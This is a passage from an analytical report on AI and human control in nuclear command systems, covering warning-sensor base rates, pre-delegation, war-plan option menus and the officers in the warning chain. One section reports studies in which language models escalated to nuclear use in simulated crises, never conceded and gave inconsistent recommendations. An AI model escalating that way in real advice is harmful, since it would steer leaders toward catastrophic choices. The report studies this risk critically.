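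AI can influence decisions in more ways during a slow crisis, because those decisions draw on many more sources. Agahi describes plans by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Given a few days, an analyst could trace such a connection back to the original images or intercepts, but someone has to do this before events speed up. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation.

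### How much AI is already in use?

Public accounts of how AI is currently used in NC3 seem to contradict one another. In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists reported that workshop participants broadly understood AI to be in parts of NC3 already, mainly early warning and signal processing. Three months later, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence of plans to put AI directly into NC3. In March 2026, the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

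Much of the disagreement between Shanahan and the workshop is about what counts as AI. The Federation's report says the United States uses "classic," rule-based AI for tasks such as fusing early-warning data from several command centers. Shanahan's examples are image-recognition models, language models and AI agents. The workshop's account of the warning system is therefore compatible with his claim that nobody has put AI, in his sense, into it. The report adds that the United States is probably exploring machine learning, that its interest in generative AI is unclear, and that much of the existing equipment is too old to run modern AI. Higgins also writes that AI already plays a role in early warning, but the example is monitoring airspace, which need not involve the missile-warning system.

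The Strategic Command statement is broader than either claim. It refers to analyzing and interpreting "vast data streams," and the command's mission extends well beyond NC3. Chambers and colleagues, for example, describe the command as the main clearinghouse for intelligence on rivals' nuclear forces. AI could be integral to that work without processing any missile warnings. Shanahan also expected AI in such neighboring systems.

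The sources conflict more seriously over what the United States intends. Saltini and colleagues report that Strategic Command's March 2025 statement to Congress called AI "central" to modernizing NC3, for uses that include data processing and decision support. Six months later, Shanahan claimed in his article that there was no evidence of such an intention. His claim holds only if "directly" excludes those uses, in which case the word would cover little more than control of the launch itself.

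Saltini and colleagues go further and think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has already begun. Their evidence includes OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the US government on nuclear matters, some of it at the national laboratories responsible for nuclear weapons. That work shows officials are testing advanced models on nuclear questions. It is weak evidence that such a model helps to assess missile warnings, because that is a separate job done by another organization.

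The accounts of present use are therefore mostly compatible. Together they describe rule-based software in the warning system and newer models in the intelligence and planning work around it. None of them identifies or rules out a trained model that contributes to the warning teams' confidence report at minute four.

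## Control set in advance and control during the crisis

The warning teams' confidence report at minute four depends on decisions people made years earlier. Engineers chose how bright a plume must be before a satellite reports it, and commanders decided how many sensors must agree before staff contact the president. These are examples of control by design, which people exercise beforehand through the rules, thresholds and limits they build into a system. Peter Asaro, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, welcomed the distinction between this and "control-in-use," which people exercise while a system is operating, such as when they respond to what it reports.

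### Choices made before a crisis

Every advance choice about a nuclear force involves the "always/never" dilemma. As Arceneaux (2023) explains in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, the weapons should always launch when ordered but never without proper authorization. Measures that make a force more reliable tend to make it less safe, and extra safeguards tend to make it slower or easier to disable.

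The alarm threshold is the most basic of these choices. A lower threshold catches more real launches but also produces more false alarms. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) adds that the right balance depends on how much lead time the response plans assume, so a plan that needs an early warning calls for a lower threshold.

Institutions do not always treat false alarms and missed attacks alike. Under the 2011 US instruction that Hayes analyzed, a regional missile warning operator who reports a launch that never happened has made a "false report" and must cancel it, while failing to report a real launch is a "mission failure." *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) cites a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main worry was missed attacks.

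A second choice is how much agreement between sensors to require. The American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree causes a delay, because the radars detect a missile well after the satellites do.

Governments also decide whether to plan for launch on warning, which means launching after detecting an attack but before its warheads arrive. According to War on the Rocks, the United States adopted this posture in 1979 because officials feared that a surprise attack could destroy its land-based missiles and command posts. The alternative is to absorb the attack and respond with whatever survives. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) compares four response policies, including waiting for the first impact, and argues that the choice depends partly on how reliable the warning is.

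Under pre-delegation, a leader authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances. This protects the "always" side of the dilemma, since an enemy cannot prevent retaliation just by killing the leader, but it removes a layer of approval.

Permissive action links are coded locks that stop anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

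### How likely is an alarm to be real?

The value of a two-sensor rule is easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

Let π be the chance of a real attack in a given period, here 1 in 1,000,000. Let h be the chance that the sensor detects an attack if there is one, here 99 percent. Let f be the chance of a false alarm in a period without an attack, here 1 in 100,000. The probability P that an alarm is real is then:

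P = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

With these numbers, P is about 9 percent, because false alarms, though rare, are still more common than attacks. In 100 million such periods, there would be about 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms would be real.

People have confused these two kinds of reliability, or at least built displays that make them easy to confuse. *Man and Machine* (2013) recounts that on October 5, 1960, the US Ballistic Missile Early Warning System reported missiles coming from Siberia at alarm level 5, which stood for a 99.9 percent likelihood of attack. People doubted the warning partly because Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. His visit was a reason to make π very small that day, but the alarm level did not take it into account.

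A system could add a second sensor with the same error rates and raise an alert only if both report an attack. If their errors are independent, the chance of a joint false alarm is f × f, or 1 in 10 billion, and P rises to about 99.99 percent. But the pair detects only 98 percent of attacks, so the chance of missing one doubles.

The second sensor has another advantage, which may matter more. It makes P depend much less on π, which nobody knows. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, warn that such probabilities may rest on so little evidence that they are "fuzzy." With one sensor, P is about 1 percent if π is 1 in 10 million, and about 91 percent if π is 1 in 10,000. With two independent sensors, P is at least 99.8 percent in both cases, so officers who disagree about how likely war is can still agree that the alarm is probably real.

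Cold War records suggest that corroboration filtered out many false alarms. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) explain in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that a possible attack seen by one sensor system led to a "missile display conference," and that corroboration by another led to a "threat assessment conference." According to their *Appendix and Supplement*, the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences each year from 1977 to 1983, but never more than two threat assessment conferences in a year. Operators also investigated the first reports and dismissed many themselves, so the second sensor does not explain all of the difference.

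### When two sensors share an error

Multiplying f by f is valid only if the two sensors go wrong for unrelated reasons. Sunlight, for example, can cause a false alarm in an infrared satellite but has no effect on a radar. But if both sensors feed a single trained model, as in the earlier example of the burning fuel depots, the second can repeat the first one's mistake. The table shows how quickly the benefit of a second sensor disappears.

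| Arrangement (illustrative) | Attacks detected | Chance of a false alert per period | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 98% | 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% |
| Two sensors that share 1% of their false alarms | 98% | 1 in 10 million | 91% |
| Two sensors that share 10% of their false alarms | 98% | 1 in 1 million | 49% |
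| Two sensors, one model that makes the same errors on both | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |

The last row is the worst case, and a good model might do much better. Fusing data from several sensors can cancel out noise and keep the system working if one sensor fails. Richter and Tom acknowledge these benefits but argue that fusion makes it harder to trace a detection to a particular sensor. They found several studies by Chinese military researchers on using machine learning to combine sensor data on ballistic missiles, and concluded that China probably lacks a firm two-sensor requirement, though they call the question difficult to assess with high confidence. Their evidence is mostly technical papers, which show more about what interests researchers than about what officers must do before reporting an attack.

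The same could happen in the United States, which Saltini and colleagues expect to use AI to fuse warning data to reduce false alarms. A fused system could still keep the two-sensor rule if separate software assessed the radar and infrared data and officers saw both assessments before any combined score. Richter and Tom would treat such separate assessments as a sign that China had kept its safeguard.

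People can also undermine independence without AI. In an appendix, Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account of how NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (wider evidence about an enemy's intentions). Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, then, fear of war could count as one sign and a faulty sensor reading as the other. NORAD also worried about sabotage, so in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to count an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack. Under those rules, it could have issued a high-confidence warning without any sensor detecting a missile.

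The rule has some logic, since a real crisis raises π. But it relaxes the check that would protect officials if they had misjudged the crisis.

Other controls set in advance also loosen in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia both require satellite and radar confirmation in calm periods but would accept either one in a crisis. Their central estimates imply that this would give leaders about five more minutes to decide during an intercontinental missile attack on the United States. Arceneaux classifies states by when they give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons: in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. He places Russia and North Korea in the early-crisis group and China in the late-crisis group. He worries about early delegation partly because it happens just as uncertainty spreads and misperception becomes more likely. A safeguard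 that looks strong in a peacetime document may therefore be absent when people are most likely to believe a false alarm.

### Authority given in advance

In late 1959, President Eisenhower approved pre-delegation instructions, which gave military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the conditions that applied to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force. Procedures approved by the president had to confirm that a nuclear attack on the United States had "in fact occurred," and communication with the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to be impossible. Censors removed the passage on what the commander could do next.

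Such instructions could be permissive or cautious, depending on the weapon. The National Security Archive found that presidents accepted almost automatic nuclear use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in some form. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times cited unnamed sources who said that elements of the practice still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

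The Soviet Union partly automated the same idea in a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand." Schwartz and Horowitz explain that once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership, and if the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

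These conditions closely resemble Eisenhower's, since both require that a nuclear attack has happened at home and that nobody can reach the people in charge. The main difference is that the American instructions relied on commanders to confirm both conditions through set procedures, while Perimeter relied on machines. On the narrow reading, Perimeter still had a human in the loop, since an officer would have launched the missiles. But the leaders who switched it on would have authorized the launch before knowing anything about the attack, and the officer might have had little information beyond the system's own conclusion.

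Perimeter could also have encouraged restraint. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. But leaders may find it easier to give permission in advance than to order a launch. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) argues that a president would feel less inhibited about delegating the decision to an AI system, because the president is only telling the system to follow a protocol if something happens later.

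Some governments might deliberately hand a launch decision to a machine, because a leader who cannot easily back down may make a more believable threat. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, with different versions of a Russian nuclear threat. All three experiments produced some evidence that automated threats were more credible or effective than other explicit threats, but the results were inconsistent. Because the experiments measured reactions to an imaginary crisis, they show why a government might be tempted to automate its threats, but not that any government is doing so.

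### Can good design replace judgment in the moment?

It helps to make decisions early, because people can write a rule calmly, ask colleagues to criticize it, test it on years of recorded data, and change it if it fails. A president ten minutes into a crisis can do none of this. Hayes describes review and configuration boards that strictly control the structure and procedures of the US warning system. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* reports that Strategic Command also tests its ability to carry out an order, from transmitting the message to releasing a weapon, and estimates the probability that crews will do everything required. If a submarine attack leaves the president no time to think, rules set beforehand may be the only human control left.

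However, designers can only write rules for situations they have imagined. iPRAW, an international panel on the regulation of autonomous weapons, illustrated the difficulty with two systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. One shoots down incoming munitions, and the other also fires back at their source. iPRAW argued that good design and continued supervision could provide meaningful human control over the interceptor. The counterattack is different because someone must first understand the situation where the fire came from and make a legal judgment about it.

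Nuclear retaliation is much more like the counterattack. Before launching, a government would want to know who fired, whether they meant to, and whether it could still stop the war. The answers depend on events that no designer can list in advance. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* similarly concludes that, for autonomous weapons in general, human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control at the point of use.

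During the 1960 alarm, Khrushchev was visiting New York, which was strong evidence against an attack but had nothing to do with radar. An engineer could have added a rule afterward about the Soviet leader's location, but that rule would not have helped in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge a satellite warning on quite different grounds.

Defenders of control set in advance can answer that people improvise badly too, and that someone free to dismiss a false alarm is also free to dismiss a real one. Both points are true, but a country with submarines at sea can still retaliate after ignoring a real warning, whereas it cannot recall missiles launched because of a false one. Rules that block a launch, such as coded locks and two-sensor requirements, are therefore safer to fix in advance than rules that permit or trigger one. This argument is weaker for a country whose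 few missiles might not survive a first strike. Arceneaux accepts that keeping tight control until late in a crisis can leave a state less able to respond.

### Rules that nobody wrote

The case for control by design has so far rested on the assumption that a person wrote the rule. A review board can read a brightness threshold and argue about whether it is too low. With a trained model, developers choose the data, the training goal, the tests and the score at which an alarm sounds, but they don't write the rule itself. The board can still approve or reject the model, but it can't read the rule the model applies.

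A learned rule would change what advance control can achieve, but this need not be an urgent problem. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, and Su and colleagues found that AI had not yet been directly linked to efforts to make launch on warning workable.

Training can build in a base rate that nobody chose deliberately. Developers who rely on simulated attacks might reasonably make half of the training examples attacks. A model trained on this data would in effect use a π of 50 percent. With the single sensor in the earlier example, its estimate of the chance that an alarm was real would be 99.999 percent, when the correct figure was 9 percent. Developers know how to correct for this, but they need a value for π to do so, and there is no good way to get one. Su and colleagues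 raise the further possibility that corrupted training data could skew a model's outputs and that the model's opacity could then lead to dangerous decisions.

If a board cannot read the rule, it has to rely more on tests. By a standard rule of thumb, if a model gave no false alarms in 300,000 quiet periods, the board could be about 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate was at most 1 in 100,000. Such a test may be feasible, since sensors record quiet periods all the time. Detection is harder to test, because nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack. Developers would have to repeat the tests whenever they retrained the model, because retraining can change the rule in ways they did not intend.

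Testing a fused model to the standard of two independent sensors would be impractical. Showing that it gives a false alert only once in 10 billion periods would take about 30 billion quiet periods, or some 57,000 years if each lasted a minute. Engineers didn't need such a test for separate sensors, because they could measure each sensor's error rate and multiply the rates together. They could do this because they understood the physics well enough to argue that the errors were unrelated. Part of that argument would still hold for separate models of radar and infrared data, unless developers had trained both on the same simulated attacks.

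## War plans and option menus

Planners decide in advance what a president can quickly order. They choose the targets, the number of weapons for each, and the level of damage that counts as success. Current plans are secret, so the best evidence of how planners make these choices comes from declassified papers on the first integrated US war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62.

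### How planners built the first plan

President Kennedy received a briefing on the plan, SIOP-62, on September 13, 1961. The text of the briefing survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) describes the military's declassified histories of SIOP-62 and the plan that followed it. The table uses both sources to trace SIOP-62 from political guidance to the president's menu of options.

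| Step | What people did | What they settled | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Approved attacks on a mix of military and urban-industrial targets, with at least a 75 percent chance of delivering a weapon to each aim point | That cities would be targets, and how much certainty to demand | President Eisenhower, the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs |
| Target selection | Cut more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations | Which places the United States had to destroy | A joint planning staff, mainly Strategic Air Command officers |
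| Weapon assignment | Grouped the installations around 1,060 aim points and added weapons until each met the required certainty | How much force to use, and so how much harm to do to people nearby | The same planning staff |
| Approval | Accepted the finished plan in December 1960 | That the plan met the guidance | The Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary |
| Menu | Presented 14 options | How a president could vary the attack | President Kennedy, nine months later |

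The required certainty strongly affected the size of the attack. If each weapon has an independent 60 percent chance of reaching its target, 75 percent certainty takes two weapons, 90 percent takes three and 97 percent takes four. According to Burr, the plan's average was 85 percent, well above the minimum. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites evidence that planners wanted as much as 97 percent for the first 200 aim points.

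According to the National Security Archive, the plan would have used three 80-kiloton weapons on a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, with a combined 12 times the explosive power of the bomb that devastated Nagasaki in 1945. Planners could reach a figure like that by applying a rule, without anyone deciding that such a city required that much force. Eisenhower had approved the guidance, but he reportedly said that the finished plan frightened "the devil out of me."

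The briefing's account of how planners built SIOP-62 includes limits meant to protect allies and Eastern European populations, but no legal review. Military lawyers now check US plans against the laws of armed conflict. One test is proportionality, or whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In peacetime, the lawyers can only estimate that advantage for a hypothetical war. Destroying a missile base might prevent an attack if its missiles are still there, but would achieve much less if they are already gone.

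### What the president saw

Kennedy's 14 options differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare. Option 1 would have launched the forces on alert, 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons. Option 14 would have launched 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons, after at least 14 hours of preparation. Burr's documents have 16 options and slightly fewer aim points, perhaps because they describe a different version of the plan. Those options also depended on the amount of warning.

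Kennedy could also choose whether to order the attack in retaliation or preemptively, and he could hold back most strikes on Eastern Europe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told him that he could rule out direct attacks on cities as well. However, they warned that executing only part of the plan would involve "grave risks," because it was "designed for execution as a whole." They also had no effective way to rework it quickly once he had given the order. A president who wanted a smaller attack would have had to reject their warning during a crisis.

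The plan had been in effect for five months by the time of this briefing. Eight days before the briefing, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a White House memorandum to Kennedy's military adviser, had argued that SIOP-62 predated the Berlin crisis and rested on two concepts that might not suit it. Six days after the briefing, the adviser sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs a list of questions. According to the National Security Archive, the questions reflected Kennedy's concerns, including whether attacks could leave out urban areas.

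Few civilians could have checked the details for him. The plan's creators established a special secrecy category for it, and the National Security Archive considers it possible that no civilian official has ever seen the plan itself. Burr's evidence suggests that it was essentially a stack of "strike timing sheets," which listed when each bomber and missile should arrive so that they would not destroy one another. Reading those sheets might not have helped a civilian much, because they showed when a weapon was due over a city but not why planners had chosen that city as a target.

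The emergency satchel gave the president a much simpler picture. An account reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2025) describes pages of text with color cartoons, designed so that a military aide could quickly tell Kennedy how many million people each retaliation would kill. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes an August 1962 memorandum in which Kennedy's naval aide wrote that the satchel lacked certain information because the president could not carry out the plan without consulting the Defense Department. Censors removed the words that would identify the missing information.

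### The search for smaller options

Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted a plan that could spare cities, at least at first. The next version, SIOP-63, separated the tasks of destroying nuclear forces, other military forces, and cities. Planners built five attack options from these tasks. By combining and withholding parts of the plan, a president could in theory choose among as many as 4,000 courses of action. Kennedy was briefed on the plan in September 1962, about six weeks after it took effect and a month before the Cuban Missile Crisis.

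The attacks remained enormous. The guidance for SIOP-63 called for a 90 percent chance of severely damaging nuclear sites and for significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. Burr notes that planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. The planning staff doubted that the new flexibility would work. Nobody could know whether Soviet leaders would respond to American restraint by sparing cities too, and the communications needed for a selective attack might not survive the first strikes.

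Burr identifies Richard Nixon as the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options. In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which directed planners to prepare them. But even a president who knew what he wanted could not quickly change the menu of options. The limited options became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, long after Nixon had left office.

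Limited options are controversial because they could make nuclear war less deadly or more likely. They give a president an alternative to killing tens of millions of people, but a president may be more willing to order a limited strike than a massive attack.

### How a menu steers a choice

Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, tested this problem on 2,957 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States would probably win, though in most versions between 100 and 40,000 American soldiers would die. They first chose between continuing the war and ending it sooner with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. The strike would kill 100,000 civilians for about half of the participants and 2 million for the rest. Later, everyone saw both strikes listed alongside the ground war.

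Among people who first saw only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40.0 percent when the smaller one was added as an option. About 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike. One participant called it "kind of like a bargain." Among those who first saw only the smaller strike, adding the larger one barely changed total support, which rose from 31.6 to 32.2 percent.

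Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, published before the study, attributed the result to the "decoy effect," in which an inferior option makes another look better. The study rejects that explanation for its main result because the smaller strike was not an inferior option. People found it attractive in its own right once they could compare it with something worse.

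The same change made people's choices much less deadly on average, since most supporters of the larger strike also switched. If the ground war is counted as causing no civilian deaths, the average choice in this group went from about 552,000 deaths to about 137,000. Whether the smaller option reduced the danger therefore depends on how likely a strike is to start a larger war. If any nuclear strike, large or small, had a 4 percent chance of starting a war that killed 100 million people, the expected deaths from the additional strikes would exceed the lives saved, but at 1 percent they would not.

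The description of the alternative mattered too. When Slovic and colleagues described the cost of continuing the war as political tension and public opposition, without mentioning American deaths, about one in seven participants chose a nuclear strike. When participants read that 100 Americans were expected to die, more than one in five chose one. An adviser could therefore influence a president's choice by deciding which costs to include in the briefing.

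A menu can also leave out the option of doing nothing. Scientific American reports a survey experiment by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, in which more people declined to launch when the list included "don't launch." The added option drew people who otherwise picked the strike with the fewest deaths. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, most people choose some form of retaliation when the list does not mention restraint. Weiner wants presidential briefings to give the option of not launching "equal visual and audio support." This would take little effort, and a president who wanted to launch could still do so.

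These experiments are better evidence that menus affect choices than of how much they would affect a president's choice. The participants were members of the public who answered hypothetical questions without advisers. A president would also hear a recommendation from the head of Strategic Command, which might outweigh or reinforce the effect of the menu's layout.

### When software drafts the options

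The planners of SIOP-62 could not rework their plan during a crisis, but software might be able to. Saltini and colleagues give an example in which targeting software reprioritizes targets and response options after a warning system detects a missile launch. Such software could take enemy bases off the menu if they were already empty, estimate fallout from that day's winds, and schedule weapons so that they do not destroy one another. That kind of scheduling was part of the eight months of work on SIOP-63.

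But people also had months to object to the early plans. The Army, the Navy and Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, all criticized SIOP-62 as excessively destructive, and the Joint Chiefs then issued more detailed guidance. Nobody would have that time if software drafted an option six minutes into an attack. The president would have perhaps eight minutes to hear about the option and decide, without a commander having vetted its targets or a lawyer having reviewed it.

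A defender of such software could answer that people never reviewed every option in the old plans either. Reviewing the 4,000 courses of action in SIOP-63 at one hour each would have taken one person about two years, so reviewers had to judge the parts and the rules for combining them. The same approach could work for software that recombines strikes people have already examined or updates their timing and expected casualties. It works less well when the software selects new targets, because nobody has examined them.

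Ranking the options also requires choosing a goal. The program in the earlier border-war example put an immediate strike first because it ranked options by the number of surviving missiles, but one that aimed to minimize deaths might have put waiting first. In 1960, the goals were written down in a guidance document that critics inside the government could challenge. A president who sees only a ranked list may not know that someone chose a goal.

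Linking the warning and targeting systems could also spread an error from the first to the second. In the border-war example, the false missile tracks could have moved the supposed launch sites up the target list. The president would then have seen a warning and a set of options that seemed to support each other, although both came from the same mistake.

### What language models choose in nuclear scenarios

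Two 2026 studies tested what language models choose in nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

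| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes all-out wars that the models did not choose, because Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, although it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose its one all-out war. Each model played so few games that a single game changes its percentage by about seven points.

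No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Deadlines appeared to strongly affect GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. That would be worrying in software used for decisions made in minutes. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the storyline.

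The second study, from August, used single questions rather than games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences about the threat. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 responses.

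In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. They recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of responses, but the share that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7. The country being advised affected this share more than the added sentences did. Averaged across the models, it was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear strategies.

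The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and on 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation and no sign that asking again might produce a different one. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness. An operator could reduce it, which would make the answers more consistent but not necessarily better, and the officer would be less likely to discover that the model could have recommended the other option.

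The order of the options had little effect in the escalation scenarios, but more in some others. When Llama 4 Maverick chose between cooperating and not cooperating on arms control, it picked the second option listed 65 percent of the time, although the order was random. A model's ranking of a menu might therefore depend on the order in which someone entered the options.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on how readily models use nuclear weapons. Part of the gap arises because one study counts games and the other counts single answers. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, independent of earlier turns, it would use one in about 27 percent of games of average length, still far below the 64 to 86 percent in Payne's games. The remaining difference could come from rivals that fight back, from the pressure to win, or from the models themselves, since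 only GPT-5.2 appears in both studies.

Neither study tested advice to a real decision-maker. Payne's models acted as leaders in a contest with a winner and a loser, rather than drafting options for someone else. Jensen and colleagues did ask for recommendations, but their fixed options left out consulting allies and asking for more information. Asking for more information might be the best advice available for a president with an unconfirmed warning. A military system would also have its own instructions, data and tools, which could change its answers.

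The benchmark also lacked a human comparison group, so it cannot show whether officers would be more cautious or more consistent than the models. Most importantly, nobody in these studies read a model's advice and then made a decision. The results are a good reason to test any such system many times before using it, but they do not show how often a president would follow its advice.

### How much control does planning give?

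Advance planning is arguably the most deliberate human control over nuclear weapons because, as with alarm thresholds, people can work on a plan calmly and correct it later. After critics inside the government objected to SIOP-62, the next plan offered more options.

The history supports this only in part. People did deliberate, but those who objected often could not change the result. General Thomas Power, who directed the planning staff, was unmoved by the criticism of SIOP-62 and wanted to continue under the existing guidance. Even after the Joint Chiefs overruled him, the new plan remained massively destructive. The planners who turned general guidance into targets and weapons held most of the control, and presidents saw little of that work.

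Planning would give a president more control if the president studied the options and the assumptions behind them before a crisis. Slovic and colleagues recommend building structured dissent and time for deliberation into both planning and the crisis itself. Kennedy's questions about sparing cities were a start, but he asked them five months after the plan took effect.

A government could protect this work by limiting crisis software to options that people have already reviewed, while letting it update details such as timing and casualty estimates. A president might then face a situation that none of those options fits, but a country with submarines at sea could usually wait while people drafted a new one.

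## The officers between warning and launch

A president who picks from carefully reviewed options still depends on other people to pass the warning up to the White House and carry the order back down. Each may act as a checkpoint, a point in the chain where a person can stop, question or delay what passes through. Their power to do this varies a lot. The table describes the American chain.

| People | What they can see | What they can do | What could happen if they refuse to go along |
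|---|---|---|---|
| Warning-center crews | Sensor data and computer displays | Question an alarm and call the sensor sites | Blame for a missed attack, if they are wrong |
| NORAD's commander, or the officer on duty there | Data from all the warning sensors | End an alarm by judging that there is no threat | The same |
| Duty officers who join the warning conference | NORAD's analysis and some direct sensor data | Question the alarm, or bring in more senior people | Little on the public record |
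| The president's senior advisers | The briefing, if someone connects them in time | Argue and ask for delay | Dismissal or resignation |
| Officers who authenticate and transmit the order | The president's codes and chosen option | Reject an order that fails authentication | Possible court-martial |
| Launch crews | A coded order | Reject an order that fails authentication, or refuse to turn their keys | Loss of their post and career, and possible court-martial |

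### Judging the warning

Much of what the public knows about the first half of this chain comes from an investigation by two US senators. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command center and a backup in Maryland. NORAD received data from every warning sensor. The other three received direct data only from the satellites and from radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles, and they relied on NORAD's analysis for the rest.

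When a sensor reported something suspicious, duty officers at these posts held a missile display conference. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat, though in practice a more junior officer could make that judgment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how NORAD's command director called the sensor sites and then told the conference whether a launch threatened North America. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by the time of the investigation.

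These officers sometimes had to assess real missile launches. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise produced a missile track whose possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a document published by the National Security Archive, officers convened a threat assessment conference and ended it five minutes later, after establishing that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

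On June 3, 1980, a faulty circuit in NORAD's communications equipment caused a false alert by randomly replacing zeros with twos in the missile counts sent to other command posts. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Its staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty officer still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions required this after any indication of an attack.

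Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts saw different numbers. According to a declassified account from the National Security Archive, the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because the same boards that displayed the attack showed nothing from the sensors.

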